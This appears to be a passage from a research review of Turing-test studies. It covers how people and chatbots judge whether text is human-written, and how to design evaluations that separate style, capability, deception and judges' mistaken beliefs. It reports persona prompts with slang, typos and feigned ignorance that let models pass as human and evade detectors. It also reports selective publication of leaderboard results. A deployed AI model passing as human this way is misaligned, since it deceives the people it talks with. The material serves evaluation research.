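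To study readout, the judges' use of the information, the researchers trained a second set of models to predict judges' choices from the same 12 features. Each feature then had two weights, one for what it really indicated (e) and one for how judges treated it (r). The researchers compared the two lists of weights with a measure they call alignment:

alignment = Σ(e × r) ÷ √(Σe² × Σr²)

Overlap uses the same formula but ignores minus signs, so it shows whether judges relied on the informative features, even if they interpreted them the wrong way round. Suppose only length and typos matter. Length has a weight of −2 because AI answers are longer, and typos have a weight of +1 because people make more of them. A judge with the same weights has an overlap and an alignment of 1. A judge with weights of +2 and −1 also has an overlap of 1, but an alignment of −1.

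| Judge | Answers compared | Task | d′ | Overlap | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | human and GPT-4 | find the AI | 1.36 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| People | human and GPT-4 | find the human | 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | human and GPT-4 | find the AI | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | human and GPT-4 | find the human | −1.11 | 0.84 | −0.76 |
| People | human and GPT-5 | find the AI | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
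| People | human and GPT-5 | find the human | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | human and GPT-5 | find the AI | 2.09 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | human and GPT-5 | find the human | 2.01 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

GPT-4 made the purest form of the mistake when it looked for the human, because it relied on the right features but drew the wrong conclusion from them. By contrast, people who looked for the human among GPT-5's pairs had an overlap of 0.57, no higher than randomly shuffled features would produce, so they were mostly relying on features that gave little indication of who the author was.

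The length of answers explains much of this. GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did, so judges were right to treat long answers as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but judges still gave considerable weight to length and too little to its denser punctuation and rarer typos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people had learnt from earlier chatbots to associate long answers with AI and had not updated that rule.

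The statistical model may also have done better than the judges because it learned from labelled examples, while each person gave a single verdict without seeing any. GPT-5 did well without labelled examples in its instructions, so the task didn't require them. But GPT-5 was judging its own writing, and it had probably read far more AI text in training than any of the human judges. The decline in people's scores from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is also hard to attribute entirely to the models, because the researchers collected new human answers for the second comparison.

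The difference between the two tasks is better evidence for the mistaken-belief view. People did better when they looked for the AI than when they looked for the human, even though the tasks were logically the same and used the same texts. They may have a more accurate idea of how AI writes than of how other people write.

### Whether judges know which cues they use

A judge can follow a rule without being able to state it. Zhao and colleagues measured judges' insight into their own cues, which they call "meta-readout", by comparing the features that judges mentioned with the features that predicted their choices. For people who judged GPT-4's answers, the alignment was 0.64 when they looked for the AI and 0.62 when they looked for the human, so their explanations were fairly accurate.

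GPT-5 was a better judge than people but explained its choices less accurately, with an alignment of 0.30 in both tasks. It wrote that detailed, readable and analytical answers seemed to come from an AI, but it tended to judge answers with these qualities as human.

Whether judges know what they rely on affects whether anyone can correct their mistakes. People who know that they distrust long answers can change their minds when they hear that AI answers have stopped being longer than human ones, but the same information may not help people who act on a hunch they can't describe. Two things weaken the case that judges know what they rely on. When people looked for GPT-5's answers, the match between the features they mentioned and the features they used was no better than chance. Each person also gave only one verdict, so the researchers had to average the explanations across each group. The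 results show that a group's reasons resembled its choices, which could be true even if many individuals misdescribed their own reasons.

### From written answers to live chats

In Zhao and colleagues' study, judges read single written responses to stories and couldn't ask questions, and nobody had told the models to pass as human. The results therefore can't directly explain why GPT-4.5 won 73% of its live games in San Diego.

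Hager and colleagues gave pairs of conversations from the San Diego transcripts to GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI text. Given only the witnesses' messages, it identified the human 89% of the time, and it did about equally well whether or not the machine had a persona. Human judges were right in 69% of the games without a persona and 40% with one. The persona prompt therefore misled people without removing the evidence that a machine was writing.

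GPTZero partly measures how predictable a text is to a language model, which people can't easily perceive. Its score shows that the conversations contained enough information to help tell people from chatbots, but not that a person could have found it in five minutes. The traits in Hasan and colleagues' statistical model, such as brevity and typos, are easier to see, and that model also did better than the judges.

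The 69% also suggests that "mistaken" is a harsh word for the judges' beliefs. People who expect a chatbot to be formal and thorough are right about ordinary chatbots, and this expectation helps them until someone writes a prompt to defeat it. The Finnish judges in *Cultural Competence in Context* had similar trouble when they treated colloquial Finnish as human. In both cases, the machine needed a suitable style to pass as human, and judges had to believe that machines don't write that way. The view that judges reward style is therefore compatible with the view that they hold false beliefs, and both seem necessary to explain the San Diego result.

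### Chatbots as judges

Human judges may fail because they know too little about machines, so a machine might seem better suited to the task. In 1996, Stuart Watt proposed an "inverted" Turing test in which a machine is the judge. He wanted to know whether the machine would attribute minds as people do, so it had to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their correct verdicts. Hager and colleagues question whether a good score shows any understanding of minds, since GPTZero does well by analysing statistical patterns in text.

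An October 2026 study from Paris Cité University, *When machines judge humanness*, found that chatbots were very poor judges. Seven chatbots, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questioned hidden witnesses, who were other chatbots or members of the research group. The judges could ask up to ten questions and averaged about seven. Agarwal (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* that the judges caught only three AI witnesses in 98 tests.

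All three had been told only to hide that they were AI and to write like a human. *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026) reports that the judges caught none of the witnesses with longer instructions, which asked for a consistent personality, short and varied answers and occasional small mistakes.

On average, the chatbots also gave people a lower probability of being human (78%) than they gave AI witnesses (88%). The study's abstract reports these averages but not how many people the chatbots misjudged. If a chatbot called a witness an AI whenever its estimate fell below 50%, an average of 78% means that the chatbots misjudged at most 44% of the people, and possibly far fewer.

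The judges' questions resembled those of the human judges in San Diego. They most often asked about feelings, memories and behaviour, and most often explained their verdicts by how authentic a witness's personality seemed and how believable its emotions were. A chatbot instructed to play a person can easily produce a personality and emotions that seem real.

GPT-5's success as a judge in Zhao and colleagues' experiment doesn't contradict this. GPT-5 was newer than the seven chatbots, it compared two answers side by side, and the machine's answer came from a model that wasn't trying to pass as human. Hager and colleagues' results suggest that the last difference matters a lot. Their judges also saw a person and a machine together. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the human in 96% of San Diego's pairs when the machine had no persona, and GPT-5.5 did in 93%, but both did little better than guessing when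 the machine had one.

The format also matters, because a chatbot that judges one witness at a time can call everyone human. GPT-4o nearly did so when Rathi and colleagues gave it transcripts of their two-party games. The d′ values in the table are calculated from their percentages.

| Judge | People judged human | AI witnesses judged human | Correct overall | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who held the conversations | 71% | 40% | 64% | 0.81 |
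| People who read the transcripts | 73% | 47% | 60% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, reading the transcripts | 92% | 75% | 49% | 0.73 |

GPT-4o's d′, which measures how well it told humans from machines, was about the same as the human readers'. This doesn't support Rathi and colleagues' conclusion that it was less sensitive to the difference than people. Its score of 49% looks like guessing, but it was low because GPT-4o leaned heavily towards answering "human" and nearly two-thirds of the witnesses were machines. A similar leaning probably contributed to the Paris result, and several of the AI judges in *Human or Machine?* also had it.

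Leaning towards "human" can't explain why the Paris chatbots judged machines more human than people, because it would raise both estimates. They must also have misinterpreted some real difference between the two. GPT-4 made the same mistake in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, where it judged people human 35% of the time and the most successful GPT-4 witness 71%. GPT-4o cited informal tone and humour as signs of a human more often than human judges did, and it judged the GPT-4o witness told to write informally to be human 95% of the time. Chatbots learn from human writing, so they may have picked up people's ideas about how machines write.

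A judge's success also depends on which machines it encounters. GPTZero was right in only 59% of the pairs that included ELIZA, whose text doesn't resemble a language model's, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time. In the group chats of Di Maio and colleagues, AI judges from several model families did worse than the 17 human participants, although they had been told they were in a Turing test. But simple classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained for the purpose beat people at most of the study's tasks.

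### The same reversal in profiles, faces and poems

Before GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than people in Turing-style tests, researchers had found a similar result outside conversation. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman reported six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to tell human self-descriptions from AI ones in job, dating and home-rental profiles. The participants did little better than guessing. They tended to judge a text human if it used "I" or contractions such as "I'm", or mentioned family, though these were poor signs of whether a person had written it. The researchers then used these beliefs to select AI-written profiles, and people judged the selected profiles human more often than profiles written by people.

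Elizabeth Miller, Ben Steward and colleagues found a similar effect with faces in *AI Hyperrealism* (2023). Their participants judged 66% of AI-generated white faces to be real, compared with 51% of photographs of white people. Those who made the most mistakes were the most confident. The AI faces were better proportioned and less memorable than real ones, and participants took these qualities as signs that a face was real. A statistical model that used the same qualities classified the faces with high accuracy, so here too people had misinterpreted useful cues.

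In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave 1,634 people poems by ten famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The readers were right 46.6% of the time, and the five poems they least often judged human were all by real poets. Porter and Machery think that readers found the real poems difficult and blamed a machine for it. Readers also liked the simpler AI poems more, and may have assumed that a poem they liked came from a person.

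In all these cases, people noticed something about the machine's work and took it as a sign of a human, but the causes look different. The face generator produced typical-looking faces because it was trained on a large collection of photographs, and nobody had adjusted it to suit viewers' beliefs. Jakesch and his colleagues deliberately exploited such beliefs, as a persona prompt does. With poems, the readers' taste may have mattered more than any belief about computers.

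The research on faces also shows that judges' beliefs are not enough to produce the result. Miller and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study and found that viewers judged AI faces to be real more often than photographs of real people only when the faces were white. They suggest that the generator had learned mainly from white faces and so produced more convincing ones. Viewers could have had the same ideas about what a real face looks like in both cases, but the AI faces had to match those ideas to be judged real more often than the photographs.

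### Whether judges can learn

If false beliefs explain the results, judges should improve as they gain experience with chatbots, and the machines' advantage should shrink. The evidence for this prediction is mixed.

| Experiment | Judges with more experience or knowledge of chatbots | Practice during the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Public two-party game of 2023 | did better | those who had played more did better |
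| *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* | no difference | accuracy rose without feedback |
| Rathi and colleagues | no difference | no improvement over 50 transcripts |
| San Diego's five-minute three-party games | no consistent difference | not reported here |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 answers | no difference | one verdict each |
| Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 answers | better at finding the AI, no difference at finding the human | one verdict each |

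The last row gives the clearest sign of learning. People who used chatbots at least a few times a week relied on punctuation and typos when looking for GPT-5's answers, and had dropped the outdated rule about length. But frequent users may differ from other people in age or education, so the comparison doesn't prove that chatbots taught them this. They also did no better than other people when asked to find the human, which was the San Diego judges' task.

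Ordinary use of a chatbot may be poor training for the imitation game. People who open ChatGPT know what they are talking to, so they learn how an assistant writes by default. This could make them quicker to trust a witness who writes differently, including a machine with a persona. People who meet a disguised bot online often never find out, so they can't learn from the mistake. Rathi and colleagues' readers likewise learned how well they had done only after the experiment.

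Deliberate training has also had mixed results. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Elizabeth Clark and colleagues tried three quick methods: detailed instructions, annotated examples, and pairs of human and machine texts. Accuracy at recognising GPT-3's writing rose to 55% at best, and the improvement wasn't reliable across stories, news articles and recipes. Training on faces was more successful. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (2025), Katie Gray and colleagues taught people for about five minutes to look for common flaws in computer-generated faces. Ordinary viewers without the training recognised 31% of the AI faces, compared with 51% for those who had it. The training corrected much of the tendency to take AI faces for real ones, as the mistaken-belief view predicts, but trained ordinary viewers still missed about half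 of them.

Some people learn to detect AI-generated text very well without formal training. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) tested people who often used language models for writing. The majority verdict of five such readers was wrong about only one of 300 articles. A single judge in a short chat would probably do much worse, because an article contains far more text than the 20 or so words that a San Diego witness might send, and the majority verdict combined several readers' judgments. Still, the readers' success is strong evidence that people can learn to read the signs correctly.

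What judges learn may soon be out of date. Judges who distrusted long answers were right about GPT-4, but the same rule didn't work with GPT-5. Judges who studied the San Diego transcripts might learn to suspect slang, and do better against GPT-4.5 until someone removed the slang from its prompt.

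## Designing evaluations that can tell the explanations apart

A machine's win rate can change with the prompt, the judges or the human witnesses. To find out which of the four views explains a machine's lead, experimenters have to change one of these at a time and check whether the lead remains. For each view, the table shows what results to expect if that view alone explains why a machine wins about 73% of its games, as GPT-4.5 did with its persona.

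| Change to the game | Capability | Style | Deception | Mistaken beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program rewrites both witnesses' messages in one style | lead survives | lead disappears | lead survives if the machine can still invent a life | lead shrinks if the beliefs are about style |
| People get advice on how to seem human | lead survives | lead disappears | lead mostly survives | lead disappears |
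| Judges learn that machines can write casually | lead survives | lead survives if judges simply like the style | lead mostly survives | lead shrinks |
| Many models play with the same persona | win rates follow ability scores | win rates follow skill at imitating a style | win rates follow success at misleading people | rankings change with the judges |

Several explanations probably each account for part of the lead, so most of these changes would reduce it without removing it. The size of each reduction would show how much the corresponding explanation contributes.

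### Rewriting both witnesses in one style

A program between the witnesses and the judge could put every message into the same style, while the witnesses still decide what to say. It might remove capital letters and full stops, correct typos and replace slang with ordinary words.

The machine should play with and without its persona, and with and without rewriting, which makes four groups of games. In the San Diego study, the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. If the persona's style caused that 37-point gap, rewriting should close most of it. If the gap remains, the persona's interests, life story or ignorance must have persuaded the judges.

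To separate capability from deception, experimenters could give both witnesses a task that doesn't involve their own lives, such as planning a holiday for an imaginary family. Rewriting can't separate the two, because the machine could still invent a hometown and a job. In the holiday task, the machine would still be posing as human, but it would have much less to make up. If it won far fewer of these games, its invented life was probably an important part of its success.

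Using a language model to rewrite the messages would be risky, because it could make the person sound like a machine. Fixed rules or human editors would be safer. Experimenters should also run games between two people in which only one person's messages are rewritten. If judges reject that person more than half the time, the rewriting itself is making people seem less human.

Message length needs particular care. In the group chats that Di Maio and colleagues studied, the AI agents' messages were on average more than three times as long as people's. The Finnish experimenters matched the lengths in every game, and *Cultural Competence in Context* suggests also running games without matched lengths to find out how much the matching helped the machine.

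Researchers could run a cheaper version by rewriting existing transcripts and showing them to new readers. The San Diego transcripts are public, and the readers in Rathi and colleagues' study were nearly as accurate as the judges who had held the conversations.

They could also look for games in which a cue favours the person, such as those where the person used more slang than the machine. If judges still picked the machine, slang can't be the reason. However, people who use a lot of slang may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than rewriting. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a similar collection of votes on chatbot answers, made up of pairs where people preferred the shorter answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

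### Giving people a better chance

The human witnesses in San Diego had a fixed reward and one sentence of instructions. An experimenter could randomly assign new witnesses to four groups and have all of them play against the same machine:

- people with the usual instruction and fixed pay
- people who earn a bonus whenever a judge picks them
- people who get advice on what judges look for, but answer truthfully
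- people who act out the machine's own persona prompt

A bonus helps people who weren't trying, while advice helps people who tried but didn't know what judges expected. If the bonus alone brought the machine's win rate down to about 50%, much of its lead came from competing against unmotivated volunteers. If only the advice did, the style and mistaken-belief views would gain support, since the people already had human abilities and lacked only the manner judges expected. If neither made much difference, the machine's conversation must have something that even well-prepared people lack.

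The bonus could also backfire, as the lie-detection research on motivated speakers suggests.

The fourth group would test Jones and Bergen's suggestion that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had played the same character. A 40-year-old playing a 19-year-old has to invent a life, as the model does. Comparing this group with the people who had advice but told the truth would show whether invention also helps human witnesses.

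Witness age should be tested separately, because the younger witnesses in San Diego also had younger judges. Experimenters could have the same judges question both younger and older witnesses, and give the machine a middle-aged persona in some games. If judges favour witnesses who sound young, the teenage persona should lose much of its lead when it competes against real teenagers, and the middle-aged persona should do badly against them.

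These experiments would be feasible. An experimenter needs about 200 games per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 73% to 60%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Four groups would take about 800 games, fewer than the 1,023 in San Diego's five-minute experiment.

### Training the judges

Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology as judges, paying judges for correct verdicts and letting them practise with feedback. In their own experiment, judges didn't find out after each round whether they had been right, so they had little chance to correct a mistaken belief.

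An experimenter could give one group of judges 20 practice games with the right answer after each, and another group the same games without the answers. A third group would instead read a short briefing explaining that machines can use slang, make typos and claim not to know things. All three groups would then judge new games, half with the machine using the persona from the practice games and half with it using a persona no judge had met.

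The briefing is the best way to separate the style view from the mistaken-belief view, because it changes what judges believe without changing the messages. If briefed judges still choose the casual witness, they are responding to the style itself, perhaps because they find it likeable. If they become more accurate, their earlier beliefs caused at least some of their errors.

Testing judges against an unfamiliar persona shows what they have learned from practice. If they do better only against the persona they practised with, they have memorised its habits. Doing better against the new one too would mean they had learned something more general about machines.

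Experts may succeed for different reasons. An AI researcher might know how to make a model abandon its persona, while a psychologist might notice an implausible life story. Experimenters should therefore also randomly assign the questions judges ask. If the deception view is right, judges should identify the machine most often when they keep checking the details of its life story. If the capability view is right, hard problems should work best, at least against a machine too weak to solve them.

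### Comparing win rates with other scores

Whether win rates reflect ability is a question of construct validity, a term from psychology for how well a test measures what it is said to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) explains that a construct is a trait nobody can observe directly, such as an ability.

AI researchers often neglect this question. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, or tests, of language models. According to a summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half gave a disputed definition of what they measured or none at all, and slightly under half offered no argument or evidence that they measured it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

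Psychologists assess a test's construct validity partly by checking whether it agrees closely with other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and less closely with tests of different things (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They found that tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge ranked the models in much the same order, so the two labels may not describe separate abilities.

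They also found a benchmark that seems to have the wrong label. Its developers designed BBQ to measure social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that simply reasons badly. Desai and colleagues compared the two explanations with a relabelling statistic:

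relabelling statistic = average correlation with tests of the rival concept − average correlation with tests of the stated concept

The calculation ignores whether each correlation is positive or negative. With reasoning as the rival concept, the result for BBQ's accuracy score was 0.15 (plausible range 0.07 to 0.23), so the score behaves more like a measure of reasoning than of bias.

Researchers could examine the imitation game in the same way. They would give the same persona to many models and measure each model's win rate against people. They would also score each model on knowledge and reasoning, on writing in a requested style, and on misleading people in games that reward deception. The set of scores that matched the win rates most closely would show which of the first three views fits best. To test the fourth view, they would repeat the games with judges from another population and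 see whether the ranking of the models changed.

The San Diego study tested too few models to establish a reliable correlation across them. *RSI Arena* (2026) notes that with ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 20 models, the threshold is about 0.45.

Even a strong correlation with ability could be misleading, because newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, including imitating a style. Desai and colleagues suggest that researchers control statistically for this overall ability. Another solution is to compare versions of one model that differ only in how developers trained them to converse.

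The ability scores should come from questions with answers that a researcher can check, because tests scored in similar ways may agree even if they measure different things. In Desai and colleagues' data, two benchmarks tended to rank models alike if both used a language model to grade written answers, and sharing a scoring format predicted agreement better than measuring the same concept did. Win rates might likewise agree with a popularity ranking because both depend on human impressions.

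### Controls for any version of the test

Games with two human witnesses show how judges treat human conversation when no machine is present. In Zhang and colleagues' study, humans scored only 64%, which is the baseline for a machine's score. Judges need to know that both witnesses may be human. Otherwise, they will look for a machine anyway, as a judge at Reading in 2008 may have done.

If judges also rate each witness separately, they should do so before choosing between the two. Otherwise, a judge who has just picked one witness may rate the other lower to be consistent with that choice.

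A trained classifier shows how much information about the writer remains in the messages. If it fails, the messages may contain no such information, or the classifier may not be good enough. Pagan and colleagues tested theirs on messages excluded from its training, and repeated the procedure three times to check that the result was stable.

A stricter check is to test the classifier on machines whose text it wasn't trained on. When Zhang and colleagues did this with conversations, their classifiers did slightly worse than human judges, although the classifiers were given only one sentence at a time. Researchers should report the result of this test too, because a classifier that only recognizes patterns specific to one model provides little evidence about machines in general. Ideally, the classifier should also use features that a person could notice, as Zhao and colleagues' did.

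Other tests that use written answers could easily adopt three of Zhao and colleagues' precautions: keeping only correct answers, showing every pair in both orders, and asking some judges to find the human and others to find the AI.

The choice of prompt can reverse the conclusion about whether a model seems more human than people do. In a study by Rathi and colleagues, readers judged GPT-4o human 84% of the time when it was prompted to write informally, 64% when it was prompted to be sarcastic and moody, and 30% when the prompt merely told it to persuade the judge. They judged people human 73% of the time. GPT-4o therefore scored higher than people with the informal prompt, but its average across the three prompts was lower, at 59%.

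Experimenters should choose several prompts in advance and publish the results for all of them. Selective reporting has affected Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result, according to research summarised in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). The best prompt is still worth reporting if the aim is to estimate what a determined fraudster could achieve, but the average is a better guide to how a model usually comes across.

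### How many games it takes to show a tie

Jones and Bergen's standard for passing, a win rate not significantly below 50%, is easier to meet in a small experiment than in a large one. On Prolific, GPT-4.5 without its persona met the standard by winning 32 of 76 games, or 42%. With so few games, its true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 53%. If it had won 42% of 760 games, its win rate would have been significantly below 50%, and it would clearly have failed.

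ELIZA's poor results show that the judges could detect a large difference between a person and a machine, but they might have missed a small one.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend an equivalence test for such cases. The researcher first decides which differences from a 50% win rate are too small to matter, say those under ten percentage points. Two one-sided tests check whether the data rule out a true win rate of 40% or lower and one of 60% or higher. The researcher can call the machine and the people equivalent within ten points only if the data rule out both.

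Using a 90% confidence interval leads to the same result when each test has a 5% error rate. The machine passes if the whole interval lies between 40% and 60%. The table applies this rule to several results from San Diego and to the Finnish test, using a standard approximation and leaving out Finland's three undecided verdicts.

| Machine and judges | Machine's wins | Win rate | 90% interval | Equivalent within 10 points? |
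|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa with persona, students | 49 of 108 | 45% | 37% to 53% | not shown |
| LLaMa with persona, 15 minutes | 84 of 151 | 56% | 49% to 62% | not shown |
| GPT-4.5 without persona, Prolific | 32 of 76 | 42% | 33% to 51% | not shown |
| ChatGPT 5.2, Finland | 16 of 33 | 48% | 34% to 63% | not shown |
| GPT-4.5 with persona, both groups | 185 of 254 | 73% | 68% to 77% | no, judges favour the machine |

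The first four machines may be equivalent to people, but there were too few games to show it. If the true win rate is exactly 50%, the number of games needed is roughly:

games = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 ÷ margin²

The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 5%. The 1.282 gives an 80% chance that both one-sided tests succeed, and 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin toss. A margin of five points (0.05) requires about 860 games, and a margin of ten points about 215. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) provides a spreadsheet and software for doing the calculation with other kinds of data.

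These numbers are minimums. If the true win rate is 52%, showing that it lies within five points of 50% takes about 1,700 games, because 52% is closer to the upper limit of 55%. The formula also assumes that the games are independent, which is doubtful when the same people play repeatedly. If each judge plays ten games against the machine and each judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.1, the experimenter needs almost twice as many games. A two-party test needs even more conversations, because the human score is uncertain too. If judges rate people as human 67% of the time, a five-point margin requires about 1,500 conversations with people and as many with the machine.

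Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule for choosing the margin. In the imitation game, it could be based on games between two people. If most people win between 40% and 60% of their games against other people, a machine within ten percentage points of 50% is no more unusual than an ordinary person.

The researcher should set the margin before seeing the results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) instead reports the narrowest margin that its data support, which for LLaMa's 15-minute games would be about 12 points. That figure is useful, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that a margin calculated from the data only rules out larger differences, without showing that the remaining difference is too small to matter.

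With enough games, a machine can be statistically different from people but equivalent to them in practice. For example, a win rate of 52% over 10,000 games would be significantly above 50% but well within five points of it. Judges would really prefer the machine, but so slightly that few people would notice.

### Other evaluations that rest on impressions

Preference leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena have a similar problem with style. Voters may prefer an answer because it is better, or because it is longer and has neat lists. Some leaderboards adjust for this by adding style to the Bradley–Terry model:

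log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + sum of (weight × difference in style)

The adjusted strengths estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. In *RSI Arena*, which used 795 votes on ten models, list items had a weight of 0.29, bold text 0.22 and length 0.17, while headings had no effect. Models with longer answers still tended to have higher ratings after the adjustment, though the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.72.

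This could mean that the adjustment missed part of the effect of style, or that better models also write longer answers. We can't tell which from the votes, because nobody varied length independently of the model. Rewriting the answers to the same length would be a better test, both here and in the imitation game.

A preference for formatting isn't always a bias, since a list can make instructions easier to follow. In a small check reported in *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers and preferred the formatted one 57% of the time. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The human figure is a sensible baseline for the AI judges, but only a rough one with so few people and pairs.

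The problem also arises with role-playing chatbots, in a setting closer to the imitation game. *SocialArena* (2026) reports that the winning reply was longer in only 51% of comparisons, and concludes that it has largely avoided the usual biases. It also claims that tone cannot bias votes in its task, partly because role-play involves little formatting. This is hard to accept because the San Diego judges relied heavily on tone in short, unformatted messages. *SocialArena* also required voters to justify each choice, but judges in the imitation game have given confident reasons for wrong verdicts.

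Developers use simulated users to test chatbots, and often ask people whether the simulated messages seem real. *PersonaFactory* (2026) sensibly has people rate a message's style separately from whether a human wrote it. But for the second question, people are instructed to answer yes if the message is as "authentic and readable" as typical messages from real users, and no if parts of it seem odd, so a clumsy message from a real person could easily fail. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes a better comparison, in which people see a user's earlier messages and choose which of two replies that user wrote. The machine then has to resemble a particular person, not just the judge's idea of a typical one.

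For simulated patients and survey respondents, humanlikeness may be the wrong thing to measure. A simulated patient can sound convincing and still describe the symptoms of the wrong disease. Hasan and colleagues' comparison of chatbot patients showed which ones seemed human, but a medical school would also need to know whether students who practise with them do better with real patients.

With surveys, every individual answer might look human while the overall results are wrong. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) therefore proposes an equivalence test without human judges. The test compares the effect of an experimental change, such as rewording a question, on people's answers with its effect on the model's answers. The model is a suitable substitute only if the two effects differ by less than a margin set in advance.

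The right design depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim | Design | Figures to report |
|---|---|---|
| The machine has a human capability | many models with the same prompts, well-prepared human witnesses, separate ability tests with checkable answers | correlation of win rates with ability, style and deception scores |
| The machine matches human style | original and rewritten messages, games between two people, a trained classifier | win rate with its 90% interval and the margin set in advance; classifier accuracy on unfamiliar machines |
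| The machine could deceive people | one-to-one chats in realistic settings, without a warning that a machine may be present | share of people who believe the machine, compared with a human; results for the best and the average prompt |
| Judges are easy to mislead | the same conversations for judges with and without a briefing or practice | d′, error rates for people and machines separately, improvement after training |
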